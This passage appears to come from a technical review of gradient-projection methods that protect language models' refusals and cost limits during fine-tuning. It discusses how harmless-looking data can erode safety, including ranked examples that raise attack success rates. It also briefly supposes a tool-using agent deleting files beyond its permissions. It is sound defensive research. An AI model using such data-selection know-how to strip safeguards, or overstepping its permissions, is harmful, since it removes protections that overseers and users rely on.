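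Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), or the two in sequence. DPO learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers. They report that in the two-stage training, OGPSA raised the average gain over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama.

These averages should be read with care, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because each is the mean of ten relative changes and a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. For Qwen, about 7.5 of the 8.8 points that OGPSA adds come from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, on which the model answered 3.0% correctly with OGPSA and 0.5% without it. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire improvement.

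The instruction-following scores are more informative. Qwen's fell from 64.3 to 51.9 with ordinary safety training but only to 64.0 with OGPSA. Llama's fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary training and to 57.7 with OGPSA. Qwen was almost as safe with OGPSA as with ordinary training, but Llama scored 45.8 instead of 59.4 on WildChat, a safety benchmark. Here the new objective was safety, and protecting the old one limited how much Llama improved on it.

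Sun and colleagues also tested how quickly a saved gradient becomes outdated. In DPO training of Qwen, recomputing the reference gradients every 5 steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35. Using the gradients from the start of training gave 1.50, no better than the 1.57 without projection. A company that saves $g_{\text{cost}}$ once and deletes the refusal examples might therefore get little protection from the saved gradient.

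OGPSA doesn't protect refusals from later fine-tuning. A developer could use it for safety training and then SafeGrad or SPF when customers fine-tune the model, but Sun and colleagues didn't test that combination.

### No direct comparison

The four methods differ widely in the data and computation they need. The last column gives the extra training computation that each team measured on its own equipment.

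| Method | Protects | Examples | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Refusals | 100 | 3.8 times the GPU memory-hours |
| SPF | Refusals | 1 | 28% more GPU hours |
| NeuronGuard | Refusals | 750 harmful, 750 benign | Within the same order of magnitude |
| OGPSA | General ability | 200 for each of two abilities | 61% more training time |

SafeGrad performed equally well with just 20 examples. With the cross-entropy loss, it needs only about twice the memory-hours of plain fine-tuning, but this version protects refusals less well.

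None of the papers compares any of these four methods with another. SPF and NeuronGuard both appeared after SafeGrad, but neither team included it as a baseline. Each method's results therefore come only from the team that designed it.

Results for the baselines they share depend heavily on the set-up. Yi and colleagues found that Lisa hardly helped Llama-3-8B, which had an average unsafe rate of 50%, against 53% with plain fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that Lisa lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 13% on a mixture of math and harmful data. Because the models, data and judges all differed, SafeGrad's 4% and SPF's 0% can't show which method is better. A company choosing between them would have to test both on its own model, and should also test a weighted sum with the same safety examples.

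### Training with rewards and tools

SafeGrad, SPF and NeuronGuard were built for supervised fine-tuning, and OGPSA's tests did not go beyond DPO. In all four, the model learned from stored text rather than from rewards for its own new answers. There is much less research on projection during reinforcement learning of language models. Null-space constrained policy optimization uses reinforcement learning, but like OGPSA, it protects general ability while the model learns safety.

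A developer could use SafeGrad's projection in reinforcement learning by taking $g_{\text{new}}$ from the rewards and $g_{\text{cost}}$ from stored refusals. The measured cosine might then be closer to zero, as the analysis in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* implies, but noisy reward gradients would make the inner product vary more between steps. If the rule removes every step that harms safety and keeps every step that helps it, this variation strengthens the one-way drift towards refusal, so over-refusal could be a bigger risk than in supervised fine-tuning.

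Agents that use tools pose a harder problem. An agent that can run commands might delete files it has no permission to touch, and a stored example of refusing to explain a crime provides little information about that risk. The developer would need a safety gradient from whole sequences of actions. As with the robot arm, a fixed set of examples is not enough, because the situations the agent reaches depend on its current policy.

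These experiments used fine-tuning tasks such as classification, math and database queries, so they don't show whether rewards for completing tasks with tools conflict with an agent's earlier safety training, or whether projection would preserve that training.

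## Why a constraint can still be lost after projection

Projection only guarantees that a very small step along the corrected gradient leaves the old cost unchanged. The actual training step may point in a different direction, be too long, or depend on a cost gradient that is thousands of updates old. Noisy cost gradients and batches without unsafe events also leave some of the conflict in place, but the failures below can occur even if the cost gradient is initially exact.

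### Adam rescales the projected gradient

Most large networks train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which don't step straight along the gradient. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. It then moves the parameter in proportion to

$$u = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with large recent gradients therefore take smaller steps relative to their gradients.

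Adam's rescaling of each coordinate can undo a projection. With $g_{\text{new}} = (4,0)$ and $g_{\text{cost}} = (-1,1)$, the projected gradient is $(2,2)$. If Adam halves the second coordinate relative to the first, the step becomes $(2,1)$. Its inner product with $g_{\text{cost}}$ is $-1$, so the cost rises again, a quarter as fast as it would along $g_{\text{new}}$.

Adam can cancel a partial projection almost entirely. If a projection shrinks every gradient in one coordinate to 1% of its size, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ shrink by the same factor, so their ratio, which sets the step, hardly changes. Because $m$ also includes older gradients that were projected against earlier cost gradients, the step may not be orthogonal to the current cost gradient. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each update, whether or not the gradient is projected.

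Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, encountered this problem when they trained a PPO agent on Atari games in sequence. They used GPM, which stores the main directions of each layer's inputs on old tasks and removes those directions from new gradients, and their own variant, SGP, which only shrinks the gradient along the less important directions. Both methods had nearly eliminated forgetting in image classifiers trained by plain gradient descent. But when Saha and Roy passed the projected gradients to Adam, the agent forgot each game while learning the next. After three games, its total normalised reward was still around 1, about the same as with plain fine-tuning, instead of rising towards 3.

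Saha and Roy's fix, Adam-GP, reverses the order by running Adam on the raw gradient and then projecting Adam's output $u$. They used it to train agents on six games for 10 million steps each, with three random seeds. The agents now largely kept their earlier skills, and SGP accumulated 12% more reward than GPM. The games had no cost limits, so these results are evidence about retaining skills rather than safety. *Adam-NSCL*, described in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023), and *Mamba-CL* (2024) also project the optimizer's output.

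The mistake of passing projected gradients to Adam might explain some of A-GEM's poor results on robot arms. Soft actor-critic usually trains with Adam, so if Wołczyk and colleagues made this mistake, the applied updates could have conflicted with old tasks even when A-GEM's check found no conflict.

Momentum alone may also interfere with projection. Hess and colleagues trained with gradient descent and applied momentum to the projected gradients. On a sequence of 20 image tasks with all the old data available, final accuracy was 28% without projection and 3% with GEM's projection. They didn't isolate momentum as the cause. A-GEM caused no such drop with the same momentum, but it may have projected far less often. In one set of runs on other images, it never changed a gradient when combined with replay.

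### Protecting the cost without reversing the reward

To first order, Adam-GP keeps the old cost constant, but it can lower the new reward. For example, if $g_{\text{new}} = (4,-3)$ and Adam halves the first coordinate, the update is $u = (2,-3)$. Projecting $u$ against $g_{\text{cost}} = (-1,1)$ gives $(-0.5,-0.5)$, which leaves the cost unchanged but lowers the reward by 0.5.

The cause is a mismatch between Adam's scaling and the ordinary distance that the projection uses, as in PCPO. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of Adam's scaling factors. Measuring distance with $D^{-1}$ instead gives

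$$d = u - \frac{g_{\text{cost}}^\top u}{g_{\text{cost}}^\top D\, g_{\text{cost}}}\, D\, g_{\text{cost}} .$$

In the example, $d$ is about $(0.33, 0.33)$. The cost still doesn't change, and the reward now rises by 0.33. Without momentum, this correction cannot cause a first-order drop in the reward.

*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) also replaces ordinary distance, in this case with one based on a diagonal approximation $F$ to the Fisher information matrix, and reports strong results on image classification. Anyone who adapts this method to a cost limit should check whether the code constrains $g_{\text{cost}}^\top F d$ or $g_{\text{cost}}^\top d$, because the first-order change in cost is $g_{\text{cost}}^\top d$ whatever the metric. For example, if $F$ has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and $g_{\text{cost}} = (1,-1)$,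 the step $d = (2,1)$ satisfies $g_{\text{cost}}^\top F d = 0$ but still raises the cost by 1 to first order.

Adding a cost gradient before Adam has a different side effect. A single large gradient stays in $v$ for many updates and makes later steps smaller. *AdamO* (2026) describes this effect for an extra term in offline reinforcement learning. Suppose a coordinate's gradient is usually 1, and one batch with collisions adds 100. If $v$ retains 99.9% of its value at each update, it jumps from 1 to about 11. Once the spike has faded from $m$, steps in that coordinate are about 30% of their usual size, and after 1,000 updates they are still less than half. This also shrinks later steps that would have lowered the cost.

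*AdamO* applies its correction after Adam and limits the correction's length to $\kappa$ times that of Adam's step, so the total step is at most $1+\kappa$ times as long as Adam's. An ordinary projection already satisfies this limit with $\kappa = 1$. A smaller $\kappa$ would sometimes leave part of the conflict in place.

To find out whether the optimizer is the cause, an engineer can log the inner product of $g_{\text{cost}}$ with both the projected gradient and the applied update. If only the inner product with the applied update is negative, the optimizer has reintroduced the conflict that projection removed. The applied update should include momentum and weight decay, because both change the network's weights.

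### A step that is too long

An update can also be exactly orthogonal to the cost gradient and still raise the cost, because the gradient changes along the way. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old cost, a step of size $\eta$ along such an update $d$ changes the cost by about

$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\, d^\top H d .$$

With $d = (2,2)$, a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 10 in every direction, the cost rises by $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 10 \times 8 = 0.4$. An uncorrected step along $(4,0)$ would raise it by 1.2, with 0.4 from the first-order term and 0.8 from curvature. Projection therefore prevents two-thirds of the rise in this example.

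Shorter steps help only if the engineer recomputes the cost gradient between them. Ten steps of size 0.01 along the original $(2,2)$ end at the same place as the single long step, so the cost still rises by 0.4. If the engineer computes a fresh $g_{\text{cost}}$ and projects again before each short step, the path follows the curve of the cost surface and the cost rises by only about 0.01 in total.

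Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for SPF, their method for preserving refusals. If the gradient of the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance, one projected step raises that loss by at most

$$\frac{L_s\,\eta^2}{2}\,|d|^2 .$$

In the example above, this bound is exactly 0.4. Over a whole run, the main term of their bound on the expected rise is $L_s\eta$ times the expected fall in the customer's loss. Halving the learning rate would therefore halve that term for the same progress on the customer's task.

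The theorem doesn't fully cover SPF as Zhang and colleagues ran it. It assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but they used AdamW. It also assumes the update is orthogonal to the whole safety gradient, whereas SPF removes only the safety gradient's strongest directions from the update. They mention projection error as a possible source of drift, but the bound has no term for it.

This failure appears in a log as a slow rise in the old cost while every inner product at the start of a step is zero. Measuring the cost gradient again at the end of the step shows the change that the first measurement misses. In the example, $g_{\text{cost}}$ changes from $(-1,1)$ to $(-3,-1)$, and its inner product with the displacement $(0.2, 0.2)$ changes from 0 to $-0.8$. The average is $-0.4$, which matches the rise in cost.

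The simplest repair is a smaller step size. Another is to set $\varphi$ in the earlier condition $g_{\text{cost}}^\top d \ge \varphi$ to a positive value large enough to offset the rise from curvature. With a step size of 0.01, replacing $(2,2)$ with $(1.8, 2.2)$ is enough, because the first-order term then lowers the cost by 0.004, about as much as curvature raises it. The reward gain falls by only 10%. With a step size of 0.1, a correction this small would not be enough. An engineer who can estimate the cost after a proposed step can instead shorten the step until the estimate is acceptable.

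### An outdated cost gradient

The same example shows how quickly a saved cost gradient can become outdated. Suppose the engineer keeps using $(-1,1)$ after the network has moved by $(0.2,0.2)$. Projection again gives $(2,2)$, but the true cost gradient direction is now $(-3,-1)$, and its inner product with $(2,2)$ is $-8$. Without projection, the inner product would be $-12$, so projecting with the saved vector removes only a third of the conflict.

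In this case, the log can show no problem, because every update has a zero inner product with the saved cost gradient even as the old cost rises rapidly. The engineer should therefore occasionally compute a fresh cost gradient and check its cosine similarity with the saved one, which has fallen to 0.45 here. If the similarity falls this quickly, the engineer needs to refresh the saved gradient more often or take shorter steps.

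OGPSA, the method of Sun and colleagues, already includes such regular refreshes. A low-rank subspace can also become outdated. In *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization*, Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the strongest directions of a language model's training gradient drift, so a basis reused for many steps can lose alignment with later gradients. Their work is about efficient fine-tuning and describes drift in the task's own gradient, so it doesn't show whether refusal gradients drift as quickly.

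### Protecting old inputs instead of old gradients

The directions of a layer's old inputs are one kind of stored reference that need not become outdated. If an engineer stores them, as GPM does, and removes every part of an update that acts on them, the change in the layer's old outputs, $\Delta W x_{\text{old}}$, is zero. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) gives a proof that a linear layer's old outputs then remain unchanged after any number of such updates. This holds for any step size and any curvature of the loss.

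This extends to a deep network if the engineer protects every layer that training changes. When the first layer gives the same outputs on old data, the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on through the network. The robot arm's policy would then choose the same sorting actions with the same probabilities and reach the same states as before, so its collision rate could not change.

The stored directions must span the old inputs, not just the old gradients. The published proof assumes that both span the same space, but the gradients can span a smaller one. An arm that never collides has no cost gradient to store, but the states it visits while sorting still produce inputs to every layer.

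*The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) also notes that, in practice, the old tasks may leave no unused directions for the new task. GPM and SGP therefore protect only enough directions to account for most of the squared length of the stored inputs. Saha and Roy set this share at 99.5% in the Atari experiments. The remaining 0.5% corresponds to about 7% of the typical input length, so updates can still change a layer's outputs on old tasks somewhat, and these changes alter the inputs to later layers.

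SGP relaxes the protection further to make learning easier. On a sequence of ten image tasks, its average accuracy was 76%, compared with 72% for GPM, with about one percentage point of forgetting. This is a good tradeoff for average accuracy, but under a cost limit, even a small change on old inputs may use up the remaining margin.

### How curvature can bend the path

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even when its first steps are orthogonal to every direction that matters for safety. They measure damage by how much less probable fine-tuning makes the answers a developer considers ideal. Their main analysis assumes that the original model already reproduces those answers perfectly. The damage then equals the KL divergence from the original model, which is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ for a small parameter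 change $\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix computed on the safety data.

Their alignment instability condition has three parts. Let $P$ project onto the few directions in which $F$ is large, $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and $\nabla g$ be the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** almost all of the sensitivity lies in a few directions, each with a curvature of at least $\lambda$.
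2. **Initial orthogonality:** the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions at the start, so $|Pg| \le \varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling:** as training proceeds, the gradient turns towards those directions, with $|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g| \ge \gamma$.

The first of their two main theorems says that the damage is at least $\tfrac12|F^{1/2}P\Delta|^2$, minus an error of order $|\Delta|^3$. The second concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time $t$ then corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If the three conditions hold, the drift into sensitive directions satisfies

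$$|F^{1/2}P\Delta(t)| \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

The proof multiplies the $\varepsilon t$ term by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $F$, a factor missing from the printed theorem. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, substituting the drift into the first theorem gives the quartic law, with damage of about $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Training for twice as long then does 16 times as much damage, so a model could seem safe for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

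An example with two parameters shows the mechanism. Let the new loss be $-y + 0.1xy$ and the old cost be $50x^2$. At the origin, the new loss falls fastest along $y$, which has no effect on the old cost. But as $y$ grows, the term $0.1xy$ makes it worthwhile to lower $x$ too. The path is approximately

$$x \approx -0.05t^2, \qquad y \approx t, \qquad 50x^2 \approx 0.125t^4 .$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the old cost is 0.125 at time 1 and about 2.0 at time 2, which matches the quartic law.

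Repeated first-order checks along the path would detect this kind of structure, although Springer and colleagues say that first-order methods cannot. A single check at the start would miss it because $g_{\text{cost}}$ is zero at the origin. At time 1, the inner product of $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{cost}}$ is about $-0.5$, with a cosine of roughly $-0.1$. At time 2, it is about $-4$, with a cosine of roughly $-0.2$. Adding up these inner products along the path accounts for the entire rise in cost.

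### Whether first-order defences fail

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections, gradient filtering and other first-order defences are fundamentally insufficient, but their drift theorem concerns descent without projection. In the example, removing the $x$ component from every update keeps $x$ at zero, so the old cost also stays at zero. At time 2, the new loss is $-2.00$ with this projection and $-2.05$ without it, a difference of only $0.05$.

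One-sided projection works almost as well if the engineer recomputes $g_{\text{cost}}$ at each step. With steps of 0.1, the projection changes nothing in the first two steps because the cost gradient is still zero. The second step moves $x$ to $-0.001$, which creates a conflict, so the projection then stops further movement in $x$ and the old cost stays at 0.00005.

Projection against a fixed set of directions fails only if the sensitive directions change as the network moves, which can happen when the region of low cost is a curved valley. The table compares the original example with two curved valleys that are not in the paper. It gives the old cost at time 2 for each, with very small steps and the same new loss.

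| Old cost | No projection | Remove $x$ at every step |
|---|---|---|
| $50x^2$ | 2.0 | 0 |
| $50(x - 0.05y^2)^2$ | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| $50(x + 0.05y^2)^2$ | 0.0002 | 2.0 |

All three costs have the same sensitive direction at the origin. In the second row, removing $x$ throughout training makes the network move in a straight line while the valley curves away, and the cost again grows as $0.125t^4$. A defence that identifies the sensitive directions only once, before fine-tuning, can therefore fail as quickly as Springer and colleagues fear. But if the engineer uses one-sided projection and recomputes the cost gradient at every step of 0.1, the cost at time 2 is no more than about 0.005 for any of the three. Most of that remaining cost is error from the finite step size.

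The third row is a problem for the quartic law. A policy that samples its action from a normal distribution with mean $10(x + 0.05y^2)$ and standard deviation 1 has exactly this KL cost. It satisfies all three conditions with $\gamma = 1$, yet ordinary descent happens to follow the valley and does almost no damage. The proof does not cover this case because it omits an error of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small.

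In Appendix B, Springer and colleagues allow the sensitive directions to rotate. They show that rotation can reduce the lower bound on drift by a term $\rho t^2$, then claim that the quartic law still holds if $\gamma > \rho$. In the third example, the appendix's own estimate makes $\rho$ about 2, so this condition fails. They describe rotation as a minor correction, but here it changes the result completely. The appendix also covers only unprojected descent, so it doesn't show that rotation makes a projection fail. Elsewhere, they acknowledge an exception for projections that continuously track the sensitive directions.

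### What the experiments tested

In their experiments, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and examined whether safety is concentrated in a few directions and whether a score computed from the weight changes correlates with harmful answers. They didn't test a projection or check whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time. They also didn't measure $\gamma$, which they think would take too much computation.

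The evidence for the first condition is also weaker than it looks. The Fisher matrix was estimated from 100 safe answers, with each gradient compressed to 4,096 numbers. If each answer contributed one gradient, as the paper's definition implies, the matrix could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues however widely safety was spread. The rapid decline among those eigenvalues is still informative, but repeating the estimate with several thousand answers would be a better test.

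Some of the fine-tuned models stayed about as safe as before. A separate model rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. When Llama learned to summarise dialogues or solve math problems through low-rank adapters, its average rating was 1.10, compared with 1.11 before training. Full fine-tuning on the same datasets raised it to 1.77 for summarising and 1.38 for math. So training on a benign task doesn't always make a model less safe, and the effect depends on how the developer fine-tunes it.

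Methods that refresh their safety gradient also provide evidence against the idea that first-order defences generally fail. SPF computes a new safety gradient at every step, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues it kept refusals almost intact, even on harmful data. This is compatible with the curved-valley example, where a fresh gradient follows the change in direction that a fixed one misses.

A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model several times with safety directions that are fixed, recomputed every few steps, or recomputed at every step. Each run would project Adam's output, and each would be repeated at half the learning rate for twice as many steps. If the constraint were lost only in the runs with fixed directions, the likely cause would be that the safety directions rotate during training. If it were also lost in the runs with recomputed directions, but less so at the lower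 learning rate, the steps were probably too long.

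## Whether measured conflict predicts later constraint loss

An engineer might log gradient conflict as a possible early warning that an old limit will fail. Three claims could support that use. First, conflict may be higher in the runs and steps where the old cost rises. Second, conflict measured early may predict later erosion of the constraint. Third, removing the conflict may prevent that erosion. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. For instance, a high learning rate could raise both the measured share of conflicting steps and the later erosion. Conflict would then predict the erosion, but removing it might change little.

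When training steps are small, the inner products along the whole path add up to the change in the old cost, so that cost can't rise without conflict at some point. It is still unclear whether simpler summaries, such as the average cosine or the share of conflicting steps, also track the rise in cost. Predicting later constraint loss from measured conflict is uncertain even with exact gradients. If a robot arm never collides at the start of training, the first conflict measurement is zero regardless of what happens later. Conflict can also be total at the best policy the constraint allows, even though that policy stays within the cost limit.

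### Conflict and accuracy in joint training

Researchers first compared conflict with outcomes in joint training, where the outcome is usually test accuracy. Most found a weak relationship, although several experiments had features that could hide a stronger one.

*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) compared two designs for a language model that learns many tasks. One has a separate output head for each task, and the other shares every parameter and gives its answers as text. The paper concluded that the design affects conflict but has little effect on how much joint training helps or hurts. The conclusion about joint training is in doubt because the paper's printed averages for GLUE, a set of language tasks, don't match its listed scores. The printed averages fall by about 2 points under joint training with either design, but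 averaging the listed scores gives a fall of 0.9 points with separate heads and a rise of 1.0 with full sharing.

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) took an image classifier partway through training on one style of picture, such as paintings. Starting from the same parameters each time, they made a single update that added a weighted gradient from other styles. They compared the cosine between the two gradients with the change in validation performance relative to training on the target style alone. The cosine and the performance change were not strongly correlated, and performance sometimes suffered more when the gradients agreed closely. The pattern was similar when they replaced the other pictures with a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty can conflict with a task and still reduce overfitting.

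This result is less surprising than it sounds. To first order, adding $\lambda g_{\text{aux}}$ to a step of size $\eta$ changes the validation loss by

$$-\eta\lambda\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g_{\text{aux}},$$

where $g_{\text{aux}}$ is the direction that helps the other styles and $g_{\text{val}}$ is the direction that lowers the validation loss fastest. The measured cosine uses the gradient on training images instead, and the two can point in different directions once the network starts to overfit. The same thing could happen with a safety limit. If an engineer computes $g_{\text{cost}}$ from the same 100 refusals that the model has already practised, it may reveal little about other harmful prompts. Conflict should therefore be measured on old-task examples that neither round of training has used.

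Jiang and colleagues found that the confidence of a model trained on the mixture, measured on the target's test images, tracked transfer better. For paintings, confidence rose and then fell as they increased the weight on other styles, and so did the benefit of joint training. For quick sketches, confidence fell throughout and joint training always hurt. They showed this for only two target styles, and an engineer would have to train on the mixture before measuring this confidence.

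Royer and colleagues tracked gradient conflict over whole training runs. Models with a high share of conflicting gradients usually performed poorly, especially early in training, but among runs with few conflicts the share predicted performance poorly. When they trained on 40 facial attributes, conflicts became more common towards the end while the loss kept falling. Noise could explain much of this increase, because it dominates the measured cosines once the average gradients shrink near a minimum.

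Conflict between particular pairs of tasks was more informative. At every model size, the quick-sketch images stood out in how often their gradients conflicted with those of other styles and in how joint training affected them. An average over all pairs would not show this.

Royer and colleagues also tested PCGrad, which removes the conflicts during training. With a small network on six image styles, it reached an average accuracy of 42.8%, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 48.0% for tuned weights. On the facial attributes, all three methods were within about 0.1 percentage points of each other. PCGrad's designers didn't develop it for a single task across several image styles, so the first comparison may be unfair to it. But neither result is evidence that removing conflict improves average accuracy.

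In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) divided a set of small photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each, and trained three target tasks alongside randomly chosen sets of the others. When the cosine between a target's gradient and the summed gradient of all tasks was lower, indicating more conflict, the solutions tended to be sharper, meaning that a small change to the weights could raise the loss more. But the cosine had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For the fish classification task, the set of companion tasks with the lowest cosine gave the highest accuracy.

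The number of tasks may confuse this comparison, because the summed gradient includes the target's own. If $K$ tasks have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, there is no conflict at all, yet the cosine between one gradient and the sum is

$$\frac{|g|^2}{|g|\,\sqrt{K}\,|g|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

The cosine is 0.71 for 2 tasks and 0.22 for 20, so a low cosine may only mean that the network trained on many tasks, which also gave it more images to learn from. Comparing different sets of companion tasks, all of the same size, would be a better test.

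Sharpness didn't account for accuracy either. Joint training produced sharper solutions both for fish, where accuracy rose by 3.5 points, and for fruit and vegetables, where it fell by 8.8 points.

These studies provide little direct evidence about retained constraints. Their tasks stay in training, so later updates can repair the damage from a conflicting update, but this repair doesn't happen once an old cost is removed from training. The results give engineers another reason not to compare conflict between runs with different settings, including different numbers of tasks.

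### Ranking examples before fine-tuning

Language models allow a more direct test of forecasting, because researchers can compute each training example's gradient before fine-tuning and check whether it predicts which examples will weaken refusals. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) ranked harmless-looking examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful answers and how little they resembled those of safe ones. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on the top 100 of these examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

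That is a real forecast, because the ranking was made before the damage occurred. But it concerns the extreme end of a large dataset, and most customers' data will be nearer the middle.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested examples from the opposite end, those ranked lowest for conflict. They started from three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the public chat model and two copies with further refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. They then trained all the weights of each version on 100 harmless examples, chosen either at random or for their low conflict ranking. They ranked examples using the 2024 method and a second method from 2025. The table shows the ASR in percent.

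| Starting model | Before | Random | Lowest, 2024 ranking | Lowest, 2025 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat model | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| Align-256 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Align-10k | 0.0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Low-conflict data did less damage in five of the six comparisons, but it still led the model to answer more than half of the harmful requests. With the 2025 ranking, the Align-10k model became less safe after training on low-conflict examples than on random ones. Guo and colleagues used only two random seeds, and they report both 63.4% and 59.6% for the Align-10k model after training on 100 examples from the same dataset, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The 29-point difference for Align-256 is less likely to be.

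These results do not rule out gradient conflict as the primary cause of the lost refusals, although Guo and colleagues conclude that they do. The lowest-ranked examples in a dataset can still conflict with refusal training. The researchers also ranked the examples at the starting weights, and five passes through the data then moved the model away from those weights. Unless the steps were too large for a first-order estimate, the refusal loss could rise only if gradients conflicted during training. The experiment does show that ranking data once, before training, is an unreliable way to certify it as safe.

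The training was also unusually destructive. After full fine-tuning on the 100 random examples, the Align-256 model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. With low-rank adapters, it scored 67.5% on MMLU, and its ASR was 24.5% instead of 85.7%. The choice of subset might matter more in this gentler setting, but the published comparison of subsets covers only full fine-tuning. General damage doesn't fully explain the rise in ASR, though, because an equivalent Qwen2.5-7B model lost only 3 points on MMLU while its ASR rose from 0 to 72.4%.

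High-ranked examples have also done much less damage in newer work. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on a top-100 set from the 2024 study and rated the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.59 on one set of harmful requests, compared with 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary data. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 1.04 and 1.00. The difference between 70% and 13% in the original study is therefore not a good estimate of the ranking's effect on another model.

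### Filtering a whole dataset

Reddy and colleagues tested prevention on a much larger scale. They computed a compressed gradient for each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, using the last four blocks of a small Qwen model. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers and fine-tuned four larger models on the rest. For comparison, they instead removed 20% at random, by an AI judge's content rating, or by the 2024 gradient ranking. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent under the GCG attack, averaged over three seeds.

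| Model | All data | Random | AI judge | 2024 ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The new ranking gave the lowest rate for every model. Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%", which is a relative figure based on Qwen's fall from 47.7% to 37.0%. The filter also lowered the success rate of a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns. Refusals of harmless questions changed by less than 4 percentage points compared with training on all the data, so the models did not become safer simply by refusing everything.

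The random control makes this some of the best evidence that gradients measured beforehand can guide efforts to prevent constraint loss. The signal also transferred from a small Qwen model to other model families. But the effect is moderate, and most attacks that succeeded on the three smallest models still succeeded after filtering.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from reduced erosion. Tulu 3 contains refusals, and the comparison doesn't include each model's ASR before fine-tuning, so a lower final rate could reflect better learning of new safety behaviour. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two safety-related parts of the dataset, and one of the removed examples the paper lists is a plain refusal to help with a crime. A refusal's gradient can resemble that of an unsafe answer because both concern the same subject.

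The score doesn't measure conflict with refusals directly, either. The 2024 ranking comes closer because it subtracts the similarity to safe answers, but it barely beat random removal on Llama-3.1-8B and did slightly worse on OLMo. The two methods differ in several other ways, so this doesn't show that including safe answers is a mistake. Small choices in how researchers compare gradients seem to affect the results a great deal.

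While choosing their method, Reddy and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers, but for gains in ability rather than losses of safety. They scored each question in a math test by the similarity between its gradient and the nearest gradient in the training data. They then tested how well the score identified the questions that the model newly answered correctly after training. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.684, meaning that a newly solved question scored higher than one of the others 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

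### How strongly the model refuses at first

Besides gradients, an engineer can measure how inclined a model is to refuse the training prompts before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues did this with harmless prompts and target answers. They built four datasets of 100 examples with identical answers but prompts that the model was more or less inclined to refuse. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused the prompts before training, and how harmful its answers to separate harmful requests were after 250 updates.

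| Dataset | Refusal loss | Initial refusals | Later harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| L2 | 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| L3 | 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| L4 | 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

The refusal loss is lower when a standard refusal is more probable. The model's harmfulness was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after training on the original data. All four datasets fell into the right order, but this would happen by chance one time in 24, and Wang and colleagues used only one seed.

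In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the initial refusal rate was a poor predictor of the later ASR, with a rank correlation of only 0.10 across nine datasets. The model initially refused 91% of the prompts in one dataset and 94% in another, but its ASR after training was 69% for the first and 5% for the second. They attribute the difference to whether the model could fit the new data with a narrow rule or had to become less inclined to refuse in general.

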